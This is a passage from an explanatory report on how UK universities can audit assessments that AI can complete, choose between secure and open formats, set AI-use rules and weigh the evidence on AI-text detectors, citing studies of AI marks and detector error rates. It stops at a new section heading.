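The central finding on assessment in *Making AI work for students* is that students can frequently use AI to do well in unsupervised work without showing the skills it tests, but this does not establish which assignments are affected. Fleming and Harrison-Graves write that many courses have made their high-stakes assessments robust while other assessments remain vulnerable, so each department has to check its own. An institution can do this by giving its assignments to a chatbot and having colleagues mark the results, without waiting for the regulator to do so.

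EconoTimes reported that students in the research described classmates who used a chatbot to finish assessed work in minutes and got marks similar to those of people who had worked unaided. One participant, whom Rust quotes, said AI had made it "close to impossible" to assess coursework fairly. The stories about classmates are second-hand, but anyone can test whether AI-written work gets similar marks by giving it to markers without telling them AI wrote it.

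### What marks AI gets

In the best-known test of this kind, published in 2024, researchers at the University of Reading slipped ChatGPT's examination answers into the ordinary marking pile. According to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for educators, the markers gave these answers grades equal to or higher than students' and almost never flagged them. *Reimagining pharmacology education* cites a study, probably the same one, in which markers missed 97 per cent of answers written entirely by AI. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so the Reading result is best read as a minimum for what they can do now.

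*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a more recent study from Durham University, compared human and AI marking. Human markers gave students' physics essays an average of 66.2 and AI-written ones 66.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI's code averaged 40.7, lower than the students' code.

For *The Lazy Student's Dream* (2025), Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik gave the free version of ChatGPT all of the roughly 115 pieces of work in an aerospace control course at the University of Illinois. They imitated a student making as little effort as possible, mostly by pasting in the questions. ChatGPT did best when they also gave it the relevant lecture notes, and the marks below come from those attempts.

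| Part of the course | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Examinations | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

Both overall marks were a B. The examination mark matters only where students can use a chatbot during the examination, but the homework mark directly measures what a student could get by using ChatGPT at home. On the projects, ChatGPT's code worked at a basic level but handled errors badly, and its reports were weak on critical analysis. Projects may still be vulnerable, because the course ran in autumn 2024 and current systems can run their own code, find the faults and fix them. The free chatbot of that time largely left this to the user.

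In *Participatory Co-Design and Evaluation of a Novel Approach*, however, students with unrestricted use of AI found it difficult to complete an entire assessment with it. The reflective commentary in particular needed a lot of correction, and some students spent about as long as they would have without AI. But correcting a chatbot's output doesn't necessarily use the skill that the assignment was meant to test.

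Readers also sometimes notice AI's writing and dislike it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. Applicants who submitted AI-written essays were less likely to get in than comparable applicants who did not. In an experiment, admissions officers often recognised AI writing and gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-generated. The penalty is probably smaller in coursework, because markers have to follow published criteria and so have less freedom than admissions officers to act on a hunch.

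A good mark can hide poor understanding even when a student hasn't used AI. Nearly half of the students in Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* worried that their grades didn't reflect what they knew. One student, quoted in slides by Wonkhe (2026), had asked classmates about theories in their own written work and found that "they wouldn't be able to explain what it actually meant". They had learned to write what the marking criteria rewarded. Chatbots are also very good at this, so an assignment that AI passes easily may already have been a poor test of understanding.

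### What AI agents add

In most of these experiments, a person gave each question to the chatbot and transferred its answer back. An AI agent in a web browser can do this too. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) gives Dia and Perplexity's Comet as examples of browsers with a built-in agent, and notes that Chrome and Edge are adding similar features. The agent's model reads the page's underlying text or an image of the page, then picks a button or text box. Software around the model clicks or types, and the model reads the page again.

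*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three commercial agents on an online survey in February 2026. Over two sets of ten attempts, Perplexity's agent completed the survey 19 times, Claude 14 times and Gemini never. A survey has no wrong answers, so this is evidence that agents can get through the pages, not that they would score well on a quiz. The evidence on scores comes from the Illinois test, where ChatGPT got 96.5 per cent on single-answer multiple-choice homework. Researchers are also building agents for the sites where students submit their work. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) used Canvas, a learning management system, as its test site.

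Agents matter most for small, repetitive tasks. A student might once have found it tedious to copy twelve weekly quizzes, each worth 2 per cent, into a chatbot, but an agent could probably do all twelve while the student does something else. Blocking copy and paste won't stop an agent that reads the screen and types. A record that someone logged in, opened the reading and spent 25 minutes on the page is no longer good evidence that the student was there.

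### How to run an audit

AI's results vary so much between tasks that a department can't rely on another department's results. GPT-4 earned 85 and 89 per cent on two programming tasks in a physics degree at the University of Hull, more than double the Durham average for code. An audit shows a department what marks AI gets on its own assignments, so it doesn't have to guess.

The process starts with the learning outcomes, because an assignment's vulnerability to AI matters only if it lets students skip something they were supposed to learn. A hypothetical history module has three outcomes: explain the causes of the English Civil War, evaluate sources from the period, and construct a written argument. An essay counts for 60 per cent of the mark and an examination for 40 per cent.

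The department then records where it assesses each outcome and under what conditions: who supervises, which devices students may use, how much the task counts and whether students have to pass it. Recording a task only as an "examination" is not enough, because students may sit one at home on their own computers. In the history module, only the unsupervised essay tests how well students evaluate sources. The department therefore learns, before trying any task on a chatbot, that it has no supervised evidence for that outcome.

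Next, someone attempts each unsupervised task with current models, including the paid versions that some students have. It helps to try twice, first pasting in the question as a lazy student would, then spending an hour adding lecture notes and the marking criteria and asking for improvements. A colleague from another department or a paid student from another course gives a fairer result than a lecturer in the subject, who will correct mistakes that a struggling student would miss. For online quizzes, the tester should also try more than one browser agent, since a department that tried only Gemini in February might have decided that agents were harmless.

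Colleagues should then mark the results without knowing which are by AI. In *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content in Digital Health*, experienced markers received ChatGPT's work mixed with past students' assignments, with the names removed. The Open University used a similar design in an older study of 55 assessments. According to the Association of Colleges, markers received 16 answers at a time, ten by students and six by AI. If the department wants to know whether markers can spot AI, it should ask them after they finish marking. Isley and colleagues' experiment suggests that suspicion alone lowers the mark, which would make the assignment look safer than it is.

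The markers should be human. In the Durham study, AI markers tended to give AI-written essays lower scores than students' essays, but human markers showed no such gap. An audit that relied on AI markers could therefore make an essay assignment look harder for AI to complete than it is. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), which used 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities, found that how closely AI marks matched human marks depended on the model, the prompt and the institution.

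Finally, the department ranks the assignments by what is at stake. A weekly quiz that AI answers perfectly can wait if it doesn't count towards a grade. An essay on which AI gets only 48 may be urgent if it counts for most of a final-year module, or if it is the only check on something a graduate must be able to do safely, such as calculating a drug dose. The audit measures what AI can do, not how many students use it to complete their assignments. HEPI (2025) saw "little evidence" of cheating in its survey, and a department might find the same among its own students even if AI could complete many of its assignments.

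### Passing with a zero in the examination

Suppose a student in the invented history module submits the AI-written essay, which gets 68, and then scores zero in the examination. The module's pass mark is 40.

Module mark = (0.6 × 68) + (0.4 × 0) = 40.8

The student passes without having shown any knowledge under supervision. Giving the examination more weight helps less than one might expect. The table shows the lowest whole-number examination mark this student would need to pass the module.

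| Rule | Examination mark needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Essay 60%, examination 40% | 0 |
| Essay 50%, examination 50% | 12 |
| Essay 40%, examination 60% | 22 |
| Essay 60%, examination 40%, and students must pass the examination | 40 |

Of these rules, only the one requiring a pass in the examination makes students reach the module's ordinary standard unaided. But an honest student with 80 for the essay and 39 in the examination would fail despite averaging 63.6, so the department would need to offer a resit and be confident that its examination is a fair test.

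The rule is also better at preventing undeserved passes than inflated grades. Suppose another student gets 40 in the examination and would have earned 45 for an essay written unaided. The module mark would be 43, a third, with the unaided essay, but 56.8, a lower second, with the AI-written essay. The student meets the examination requirement either way.

Real modules have the same weakness. Pimbblet and Morrell (2024), in *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?*, gave GPT-4 the assessments for the Hull physics degree, where the pass mark is also 40. It got 38 per cent in the electricity and magnetism examination but passed the module with 63 because of its marks on the two programming tasks. These tasks count for half the module and contributed 43.7 marks. If students do these tasks unsupervised, someone could use AI for them and pass with a blank examination paper. In a first-year laboratory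 module, GPT-4 averaged 55 despite a zero for laboratory skills, but failed because Hull requires students to pass the laboratory work.

### One module or the whole degree

Auditing one module is quick, and the person who runs it can usually act on the result. But it can miss a problem that builds up across a degree. Three lecturers might each accept an essay that AI could write because they assume another module tests the same skill in an examination, when none does.

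Between November 2023 and February 2024, Pimbblet and Morrell put every examination and piece of coursework in a whole degree through GPT-4, splitting up questions and coaching it to get the best answers they could. It failed the compulsory laboratory work and the final project's viva, an oral examination. Without those requirements, it would have earned an upper second. Pimbblet and Morrell marked the work themselves, knowing that GPT-4 had produced it, and the model is long out of date, so the marks are poor evidence of what AI can do now. The method is still useful because it identified the few assessments that would have kept a student who relied entirely on AI from graduating.

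The end of a degree is late to discover, through a viva, that a student has learned very little. A viva also doesn't show whether the student's other marks are deserved, but condition B4 requires each assessment to be valid.

The two kinds of audit work best together. Each module leader can test their own assignments and enter the results in one shared table for the degree, with a row for every outcome that graduates must meet. The course director can then look for rows with no supervised assessment. If there isn't time to test everything, the final year is usually the best place to start, because it tends to count most towards the degree class.

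### Signs that an audit has failed

A common cause of wrong audit results is testing with an old or weak model. Pimbblet and Morrell had to describe some diagrams to ChatGPT in words, but current models read diagrams directly, so a department that filled its problem sheets with diagrams because of this finding would have gained very little. An audit record with only the note "tested with ChatGPT", and no version or date, is almost useless.

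Another warning sign is that a department has excused an assignment from testing because it is "authentic", meaning that it resembles work people do in their jobs. A business case for a new health app is authentic, but office workers now ask AI to draft such documents. Asking students to use their own experience or local data makes the task harder for AI only if someone checks that the experience happened and the data are real, because a chatbot can invent both.

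A department can also audit its assessments properly but never repeat the audit. Fleming and Harrison-Graves say that assessment needs "urgent and ongoing attention", and a result from last autumn may no longer hold after the next model release. The first audit takes the most work. If the department keeps its prompts, sample scripts and marking criteria, it can retest its highest-stakes assignments in a few days each summer, in time to change them before students arrive.

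## Choosing between secure and open assessment

When a department finds that AI can complete an assignment, it can either assess students under conditions that keep AI out or redesign the task on the assumption that they will use it. In *Making AI work for students*, the OfS and Advance HE often prefer secure assessment because it gives high confidence that students are showing their own knowledge and skills. They also welcome well-designed open assessments that reflect how people apply a subject in the real world.

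Keeping AI out of an assessment establishes who did the work, but the task may still test the wrong thing. For example, a supervised multiple-choice test gives little evidence of whether a student can plan a research project. The choice therefore depends on the learning outcome, and also on what the department can afford.

### How Bath sorts its assessments

The University of Bath requires every assessment to be either secure or open, a rule known as the two-lane model. Bath's *The Two-Lane Approach to GenAI Assessment Categorisation* (2023) explains that the university adopted a three-part scheme in 2024/25. Students could not use generative AI in Type A assessments, could use it for specific purposes in Type B and had to use it in Type C. The two lanes replaced these types in September 2026.

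The University of Bath calls its secure lane "closed". An assessment belongs there only if its conditions prevent students from using AI, so a ban alone is not enough. According to Bath's *Teaching and assessing in the Two-Lane framework* (2026), invigilated written, practical and oral examinations qualify if students cannot access AI tools. All written or recorded coursework is open, as is any examination in which a student could feasibly use AI.

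To sort a task, staff start from its learning outcomes. The test in the University of Bath's student guide, *A question you have probably already asked yourself*, is whether students can demonstrate those outcomes "regardless of the tools available". If they can't, the assessment belongs in the closed lane. For example, if an engineering module expects students to calculate the load on a beam by hand, the department has to test this in the closed lane because a chatbot can do the whole calculation. If the module also expects students to choose between bridge designs using any professional software, that part could be open.

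In the open lane, lecturers explain where AI is likely to help or harm the work, and students decide whether to use it. Lecturers no longer list permitted and forbidden uses. Bath supports Microsoft Copilot, which every student can use through a university login, and asks staff to check whether paid tools give some students an advantage. If a task requires AI and a student objects on ethical or religious grounds, staff should consider another way for that student to meet the outcomes.

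The weak point in Bath's approach is the changeover, because any coursework it had labelled Type A became open in September. Students could therefore be barred from using AI on an essay in May but allowed to use it in October, with the same question and marking criteria. The new label is more accurate, but the mark is no better as evidence of what the student can do. Bath does tell staff to check each assessment against its learning outcomes and to think about how their assessment strategy should change for 2027/28.

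Fleming and Harrison-Graves claim that the two-lane model has made Bath's assessments more resilient, but Bath's guidance gives no figures on marks, misconduct or learning to support this. The two lanes took full effect only in the month the research ended, so no year group had yet finished a year under the new rules. Staff had begun redesigning assessments during 2025/26, and some may already have been harder to complete with AI. Even so, the claim is best read as a judgement about the model's design.

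Bath is still ahead of many institutions. In *The Perfect Storm*, the QAA reported that two-lane models appeared in its reviews more often as an intention in policy or guidance than as established practice, so an institution that says it has adopted the model may have done little to put it into practice.

### Where the model came from

The University of Sydney set out the two lanes in *What to do about assessments if we can't out-design or out-run AI?* in July 2023. It saw no "viable middle ground" between them because students may well use AI in any assessment that is not secure.

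The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* explains that staff cannot reliably prevent or detect the use of AI in unsupervised work, and that a restriction they cannot enforce damages the validity of the assessment. If a lecturer allows AI for checking grammar but not for drafting, a less honest student who ignores the rule gets a better essay than an honest student who follows it, so the difference in their marks partly measures honesty. Sydney therefore rejects "traffic light" schemes like the one Bath used.

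The University of Sydney took two years to turn the idea into university-wide policy. Under rules that took effect in the second semester of 2025, lecturers cannot prohibit AI in open assessments. The university's *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence* describes how staff sorted that semester's assessments into new categories, each marked secure or open. Sydney started with final-year assessments and expected to need another two or three years to fit whole degrees to the model. An English university that began in 2026 would probably not finish before 2029.

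Students can sometimes use AI in Sydney's secure lane. An architecture student might use an image generator during a supervised meeting with a mock client, if using such tools well is one of the learning outcomes. Supervision lets the examiner control which tools students use and see how they use them.

Sydney uses secure assessments mainly to check that students have met the outcomes of a whole degree or major, and open ones mainly to help them learn. Some modules can therefore have only open assessments. Students who use AI to do their open assessments should, in theory, fail the secure ones later.

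English institutions would have to adapt this part of Sydney's approach, which relies on Australian standards that emphasise the outcomes of a whole course. Condition B4 in the Office for Students' *Regulatory framework* instead requires each assessment to be valid and reliable. An English university can still run a module with only open assessments, but each one has to be valid in its own right.

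Weighting raises a similar problem. Sydney originally suggested giving open assessments more weight than secure ones, because students should put most of their effort into learning. In England, where module marks count towards the degree class, this would give the most weight to the marks that AI can most easily inflate. Some departments at Sydney have considered grading only the secure assessments and making the open ones pass/fail, which would suit degrees in England better.

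Other Australian universities have set different rules. The University of Melbourne's *Secure assessment* requires half of the assessment in each subject to be secure, unless the degree as a whole has a plan for confirming what students have learned. This rule is easy to check, but a student could do badly in the secure half and still pass with marks from the open half. Curtin University (2026) counts online examinations as secure if software monitors them, while Sydney requires supervision in person. Curtin's rule is easier for students who live far from campus, but it depends on the software detecting a second device outside the camera's view.

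The University of New South Wales (UNSW) had been recommending a scale with several levels of permitted AI use. UNSW's *2 lanes or 6 lanes?* called the two-lane approach "brilliant at focussing the mind" but said that it "over-simplifies to make a point". A longer scale gives students more detailed advice, but it works as a set of rules only if staff can tell which level a student kept to, and in unsupervised work they usually can't. UNSW has since announced a simpler approach with three categories (UNSW, 2026).

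### Comparing the secure formats

Fleming and Harrison-Graves list examinations, presentations, performances and practical assessments as ways to keep AI out. The comparison below is based on how each format works rather than on a trial comparing them.

| Format | Tests well | Reliability | Cost | May disadvantage | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book examination | Recall, explanation, structured problems | Good if everyone answers the same questions | Low per student, but needs large rooms | Slow writers, students who panic under time pressure | Research, redrafting, use of tools |
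| Oral examination | Depth of understanding | Weaker, because questions and examiners vary | High in staff time | Anxious students, students with speech or hearing impairments | Extended written argument |
| Presentation with questions | Explaining and defending work | Moderate, because topics differ | Medium to high | Much the same students as oral examinations | Anything the questions do not reach |
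| Practical | Hands-on skill | Good with set tasks and a shared checklist | High in equipment and observers | Some students with physical or sensory impairments | Written argument, wider theory |
| Performance | Technique and interpretation | Depends on judgement, so panels help | High in venues and examiners | Students with stage fright or some physical impairments | Research and written analysis |

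According to the University of Melbourne's *Securing Assessment Design*, good examinations can assess how students apply a subject, organise information and solve problems, as well as what they remember. They can also be open-book. In a 2026 environmental law module at the University of Sydney, students had 15 minutes of reading time and then an hour to write two short essays by hand. They could bring printed or handwritten materials but could not use devices. A test like this stops students using AI during the exam and still lets them work from sources, although an hour leaves no time to rethink an argument.

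Oral examinations get their validity from follow-up questions. If a student recommends a treatment, the examiner can ask what would change if the patient were pregnant. This freedom also makes the marks less reliable, because one student may get easier follow-ups than another. The University of Queensland's *Zoom invigilated exams for external students* describes one remedy. Examiners use a standard set of criteria for all third-year veterinary students, who take a one-hour examination that is part written and part oral.

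A chatbot can write the slides and script for a presentation, and a student can rehearse them without understanding either. The University of Sydney therefore classes presentations as open assessment, but live questions afterwards as secure. Replacing an essay with a ten-minute talk and no questions does little to stop students from presenting a chatbot's work as their own.

Practicals are the best choice where the outcome is something students do with their hands. Queensland's veterinary students take several, including one on examining animals and another on surgery and anaesthesia. Using several tasks makes the overall result depend less on whether a student gets a difficult animal. Performances work just as directly for music or drama, but they would be hard to justify in history.

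Melbourne also counts observed work placements and closely supervised projects as secure formats. Unlike an examination, both can cover weeks of work.

A department can also spread its checks over several assessments. *What does it actually mean to secure an assessment?*, published by HERDSA, an Australasian society for higher education research, argues that many partly secure assessments across a degree give more assurance than a single high-stakes examination. This holds only if the assessments have different weaknesses. Suppose a student who has learned very little has a 30 per cent chance of using AI to get through any one of five partly secure tasks. If the chances are independent, the chance of getting through all five this way is about 0.2 per cent (0.3⁵). But if a hidden phone that works in one task would work in all of them, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

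### What oral examinations cost

In a hypothetical module with 200 students, marking each essay once, at 30 minutes per essay, takes 100 staff hours. A 20-minute oral examination with two examiners takes 40 minutes of staff time per student, or about 133 hours for the module.

The second examiner accounts for the whole of the extra cost. The table compares other arrangements, all with invented timings.

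| Arrangement for 200 students | Calculation | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, one marker | 200 × 30 minutes | 100 |
| Oral, two examiners | 200 × 20 minutes × 2 | 133 |
| Oral, one examiner, with a colleague checking 20 recordings | 220 × 20 minutes | 73 |
| Essay, plus a 10-minute oral with one examiner | 200 × 40 minutes | 133 |
| Written examination, 20 minutes' marking each, five invigilators for 2.5 hours | 200 × 20 minutes + 12.5 hours | 79 |

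The oral is cheaper than the essay if there is only one examiner, but students then lose the protection of a second opinion. A recording can show that the examiner asked unfair questions, but only after those questions have harmed the student. The written examination is also cheap if the university has a room for 200 people.

The totals leave out setting questions, resits and timetabling. If the two examiners need five minutes after each student to agree a mark, the 133 hours become 167. One pair examining for six hours a day, with no gaps, would need 12 days to see everyone. By then the first students would have told the rest what to expect, so the department would also need a large bank of questions of similar difficulty.

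Replacing an essay with an oral creates much less extra work than adding an oral to the essay, but adding one is easier to get through a committee. Bath suggests spot-check orals for work that needs an extra safeguard, but warns that they suit smaller groups and that the workload must be sustainable. Checking one student in ten would take very little time and might deter the others from misusing AI, but it would not show what the unchecked students knew.

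### When an open task works

An open task is valid if a student's own knowledge still makes a large difference to the mark when everyone can use AI. Bath advises staff to set work that calls for judgement, synthesis and critique, and to consider asking for drafts, sample prompts or an explanation of the student's choices. This advice is sensible, but it does not guarantee a valid assessment, because a chatbot can also critique its own answer and invent the explanation.

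Suppose a public health module aims to teach students to judge whether evidence supports a local policy. In a weak open task, students have a chatbot write a briefing on a proposed sugar tax, then submit 500 words on its flaws, but the chatbot can write both. In a better task, students use any tools they like to write a recommendation to the council. A week later, each spends ten minutes with a tutor, who changes one fact, such as the cost of collecting the tax, and asks whether the recommendation still stands. Students who submitted an argument they didn't understand will probably struggle to answer.

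In the two-lane model, the written recommendation is an open assessment and the conversation is a separate, secure one. Each needs its own criteria and mark. If the conversation carries no marks and exists only to find out who wrote the recommendation, students will reasonably see it as a misconduct interview.

To test the written part before using it, the department could ask someone who has passed the module and someone who has never studied the subject to attempt it with the same AI tools. Scores of 74 and 70 respectively would suggest that the task measures very little of what the module teaches, while 74 and 48 would suggest that it measures much more. Two people are too few for a firm conclusion, but a gap of four marks would be a good reason to rethink the task.

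Open tasks can also fail when they require too much evidence. Many institutions now ask students for drafts and notes to show how they reached the final version. Students told the QAA that this sometimes felt like a check on whether they had cheated, and staff worried about creating a culture of surveillance. Staff also feared the marking, and one described the prospect of "70-page evidence" for each assessment. Evidence of process is more useful when it is short and students earn marks for something in it, such as a good reason for abandoning an early idea.

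Even a valid open task can be unfair to students who choose not to use AI. Some students told the QAA that AI had raised the standard markers expect. Bath lets students avoid AI where a task does not require it, but they may still compete with classmates who used a chatbot to polish their prose. Markers can reduce this advantage by giving few marks for fluency, unless good writing is one of the learning outcomes. Students may also have unequal access to AI, and Sydney tells lecturers never to require a paid tool.

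Some open work does not need to measure achievement precisely, because its purpose is practice. Rust notes that assessment has more than one function, and warns against abandoning coursework in the search for assessments that AI cannot do. Removing marks from open work would take away much of the incentive to cheat, but it could also leave students with no incentive to do the work, so Sydney keeps some credit for open tasks.

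### What examinations leave out

Six days after the report came out, Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, said returning to in-person assessment would be the "worst thing" the sector could do. Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) reported that Coate considered such assessment a poor test of students' skills. Graduates rarely work alone, from memory and under time pressure, so exams that require all three may reward habits they will seldom need again.

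This is a strong objection to replacing all coursework with closed-book examinations, but the OfS has not asked for that. Supervised assessment can include notes, software, laboratory work or a conversation about a project. Students also need to be able to do some things unaided, if only to notice when a chatbot is wrong. Dunbar-Morris, in *AI, assessment and belonging*, expects institutions to offer both AI-free and AI-supported assessment routinely, because students have to learn to think without AI and to use it well.

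The objection is hardest to answer for the dissertation, a long research project that many students write in their final year. Students spend months finding a question, reaching a dead end and starting again, which no examination can reproduce. Melbourne counts a substantial project as secure if a supervisor follows it closely throughout, while Sydney classes a dissertation as open. Either could be right about a particular student, depending on how closely the supervisor was involved. A supervisor who has discussed the data every fortnight knows a good deal about who did the work. If the supervisor has met the student only three times, an oral examination at the end would help, though it would add to the cost.

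### Disabled and anxious students

Morgan (2026) argues in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind* that returning to examinations and oral assessment risks building disadvantage into degrees. At least one in five UK students studying in their home country report a disability. Some disabled students use AI to organise their ideas or to ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask a person. The Equality Act 2010 requires universities to make reasonable adjustments for disabled students, and to consider these before introducing a new rule rather than waiting for a complaint.

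The law makes an exception for competence standards, the levels of knowledge or skill a student must reach. A university does not have to lower these standards, but it does have to adjust how it tests them. This distinction decided *University of Bristol v Abrahart*, which followed the death of Natasha Abrahart, a physics student. The university argued that the oral assessments were part of the standard and so needed no adjustment. It lost on this point in the County Court and again in the High Court in 2024.

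A department that turns to oral examinations because of AI therefore has to know what it is testing. If the learning outcome is to explain an experiment, a student with severe social anxiety could answer the same questions in writing, in a supervised room. If the outcome is to interview a patient, speaking is part of the skill, so the department has less scope to change the format. It could still offer a quieter room, breaks or a familiar examiner. Australian Catholic University's *What are secure assessments?* also says that secure assessments should accommodate reasonable adjustments.

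Morgan goes further and argues that AI itself can be a reasonable adjustment when a neurodivergent student does the thinking and AI helps put it into writing. Whether this would undermine the assessment again depends on the learning outcome being tested. A biology student who uses a chatbot to organise notes on cell division may still have to show the knowledge being tested. If the module tests whether students can construct an argument, the same help would do part of the assessed work. Supervision makes it easier to allow help that leaves the assessed work to the student, since the university can supply a computer with only the agreed tools.

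Some adjustments take little staff time. If 40 of the 200 students in the invented module each needed 25% more time for their oral examination, two examiners would spend less than seven extra hours in total. Designing an equivalent written version would take longer, but the department could reuse it each year.

### Rooms and staff time

The QAA's staff participants repeatedly raised workload as a concern. Oral examinations, process portfolios and realistic projects take more time to design, run and mark, and institutions are adopting them while budgets shrink. Staff also struggled to find rooms large enough for in-person examinations. These limits affect quality as well as speed, because a tired examiner is unlikely to ask questions as good on the twelfth day of oral examinations as on the first.

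The most promising response is to hold secure assessments less often. The University of Sydney acknowledges that they need more resources, and advises placing them at meaningful points in a degree instead of in every module. If the 200 invented students each take six modules a year, a 20-minute oral with two examiners in every module would take 800 staff hours. A single 40-minute oral covering the whole year, also with two examiners, would take about 267. Queensland similarly examines material from five veterinary courses together.

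Combining assessments has risks. One bad day can affect more of a student's marks, so students need a fair chance to resit. Lecturers from different modules also have to agree on what to ask, which is difficult if they are used to running their modules alone. Unless the department drops some of the old assignments or stops grading them, it will add an examination without reducing marking. Sydney forecasts that its model will eventually reduce workload.

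McVitty thinks institutions will have to improve their teaching staff's skills in course and assessment design, and that this will be harder for those that never recruited for such skills. A university with little money could start with heavily weighted final-year modules that have no secure assessment. Sydney also started with its final years. The university also needs to start early. Bath warns staff that consumer protection rules limit how far they can change assessments during the year, so a department that discovers a problem in November may have to wait until the following autumn to fix it.

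## Setting rules on AI use and handling suspected breaches

Institutions will need years to make enough of their assessment secure, and until then much coursework will depend on rules on AI use. Many institutions have introduced AI policies, according to *Making AI work for students*, but students are often unsure what these policies allow, and staff usually cannot establish whether a student has followed them.

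Some policies are hard to find. For *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026), Illingworth searched on one day in February for the policies of 163 UK degree-awarding institutions, and could read only 96 without logging in. Some of the other 67 probably keep theirs on internal sites that students can reach, so the share with no policy is probably lower than 41 per cent.

A more common problem is that students face conflicting rules. Staff told the QAA for *The Perfect Storm* that one module leader might accept a use of AI that another on the same degree would treat as misconduct. Some students also go on placements where the employer encourages AI and return to a university that restricts it.

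### The kinds of rule in use

Most of the examples below come from the policies Illingworth read. The last is invented.

| Kind of rule | Example | Use to an honest student | What staff would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Canterbury Christ Church prohibits AI in assessed work | A simple answer | Whether the student used any AI |
| Graded scale | Stirling has five levels, from prohibition to creative use | The same terms in every module | Which level the student kept to |
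| Declaration | Loughborough asks students to save AI outputs, acknowledge the tool, describe its use and reference it | A way to be open about AI use | Whether the declaration is complete |
| Task-by-task rule | "AI may explain error messages but not write your functions" | An answer for the work in hand | Whether the student kept to each instruction |

The QAA's reviewers found that declarations about AI use had become almost routine at institutions that had engaged with AI, often alongside a statement of what each assignment allowed. The OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, accepts either a separate AI policy or rules within the existing misconduct procedure, but expects that particular subjects or modules will often need more detailed guidance.

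Declarations work only if students are truthful. Liverpool's policy warns that a student who refuses to declare their AI use "may be attempting to hide the fact" that the work is not their own. Illingworth objects that this treats silence as guilt. Refusing to answer is more suspicious than forgetting to fill in a form, but neither proves that AI wrote the work.

### What an unenforceable rule can still do

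None of these rules makes an unsupervised assessment valid, because students who ignore a rule that staff cannot check can get higher marks than those who obey it, as the University of Sydney argues. Such rules can still guide students who want to do the right thing, especially if they come with a reason. In the invented programming module, the lecturer could explain that students will have to write similar functions in a supervised test in May, which gives them a good reason to practise at home even though nobody can check that they do.

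A clear rule also lets an institution act when it discovers a breach. In one case, a student admitted in an interview that they had used AI to help write their dissertation but had not acknowledged this on the declaration form. The university gave the dissertation zero. The OIA rejected the student's complaint, partly because the policy made clear that failing to reference AI use was misconduct and the university had drawn the student's attention to it.

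Institutions can also set fewer rules and give more advice. A Durham University policy for courses it runs with the Church of England separates misconduct from "unwise or unethical" uses of AI, which do not go through the misconduct process. Illingworth praises this approach and argues that policies should say outright that the university trusts its students. He cites a 2001 review in which self-reported cheating was lower at institutions with honour codes. The review predates chatbots, and the institutions with honour codes may have differed in other ways too. Illingworth accepts that universities that trust their students still need assessments that can withstand misuse.

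### How AI detectors work

Some institutions try to enforce their rules with AI detectors, while others refuse to use them. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text in order and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of N words:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log P(each word, given the words before it))

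If the model gives every word a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5; if the probability is one in fifty, the perplexity is 50. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so their text often has low perplexity, but so does plain human writing.

Other detectors are classifiers, trained on many labelled examples to separate human from AI writing. They can pick up patterns other than predictability. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) found almost no relationship between perplexity and the scores of Plagramme, a commercial detector.

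Plagiarism software can show the page a student copied from, but an AI detector gives only a score or a label. As Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, this means nobody can check the result against a source. The user or the manufacturer also has to choose the score at which the detector flags a text. Raising that score reduces false positives (human texts flagged as AI) but increases false negatives (AI texts the detector misses).

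### Error rates in recent tests

The best commercial detectors are now good at recognising text written entirely by AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found error rates near zero for one called Pangram, while an open-source detector misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors, and none missed more than 0.7 per cent of AI text produced from simple prompts, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. They missed far more when the AI imitated a particular author.

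Detectors do worse when AI rewrites something a person wrote. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on the abstracts, or summaries, of scientific papers. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Google's Gemini either rewrite each paper's abstract or write a new one from the article, then put the results through a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI text. The table gives their figures for papers from 2013 to 2015.

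| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 495 human passages | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% | At most 0.7% |
| Epoch AI, same passages | Originality.ai | 3.8% | At most 0.7% |
| *Large Language Model Turnover*, 5,000 human abstracts | Pangram | 0.02% | 26.5–45.2% of rewrites, depending on the field |
| Karr and colleagues, 306 human abstracts | Pangram | 0% | 2.6% of new abstracts, 35.6% of light rewrites, 98.5% after humanising |
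| Karr and colleagues, same abstracts | GPTZero | 0% | 15.7% of new abstracts, 62.4% of light rewrites, 96.0% after humanising |

Detectors are therefore likely to flag a whole essay that a student copies unchanged from a chatbot, but very unlikely to flag one that the student has also put through a humaniser.

The low false positive rates depend on how an institution uses the software. Isley and colleagues found that false positives rose when they also counted texts the detectors labelled "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. A student's risk of being wrongly flagged also grows with each piece of work checked. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of essays at random, a student who wrote 24 honest essays during a degree would have about a 21 per cent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99²⁴). In practice the errors probably fall repeatedly on the same students, because a writing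 style that triggers the detector once may do so again.

These results may not carry over to English coursework, because abstracts are shorter and more formal than most student essays. The tests also did not cover Turnitin, the detector used in at least three of the OIA's published cases.

### Students writing in a second language

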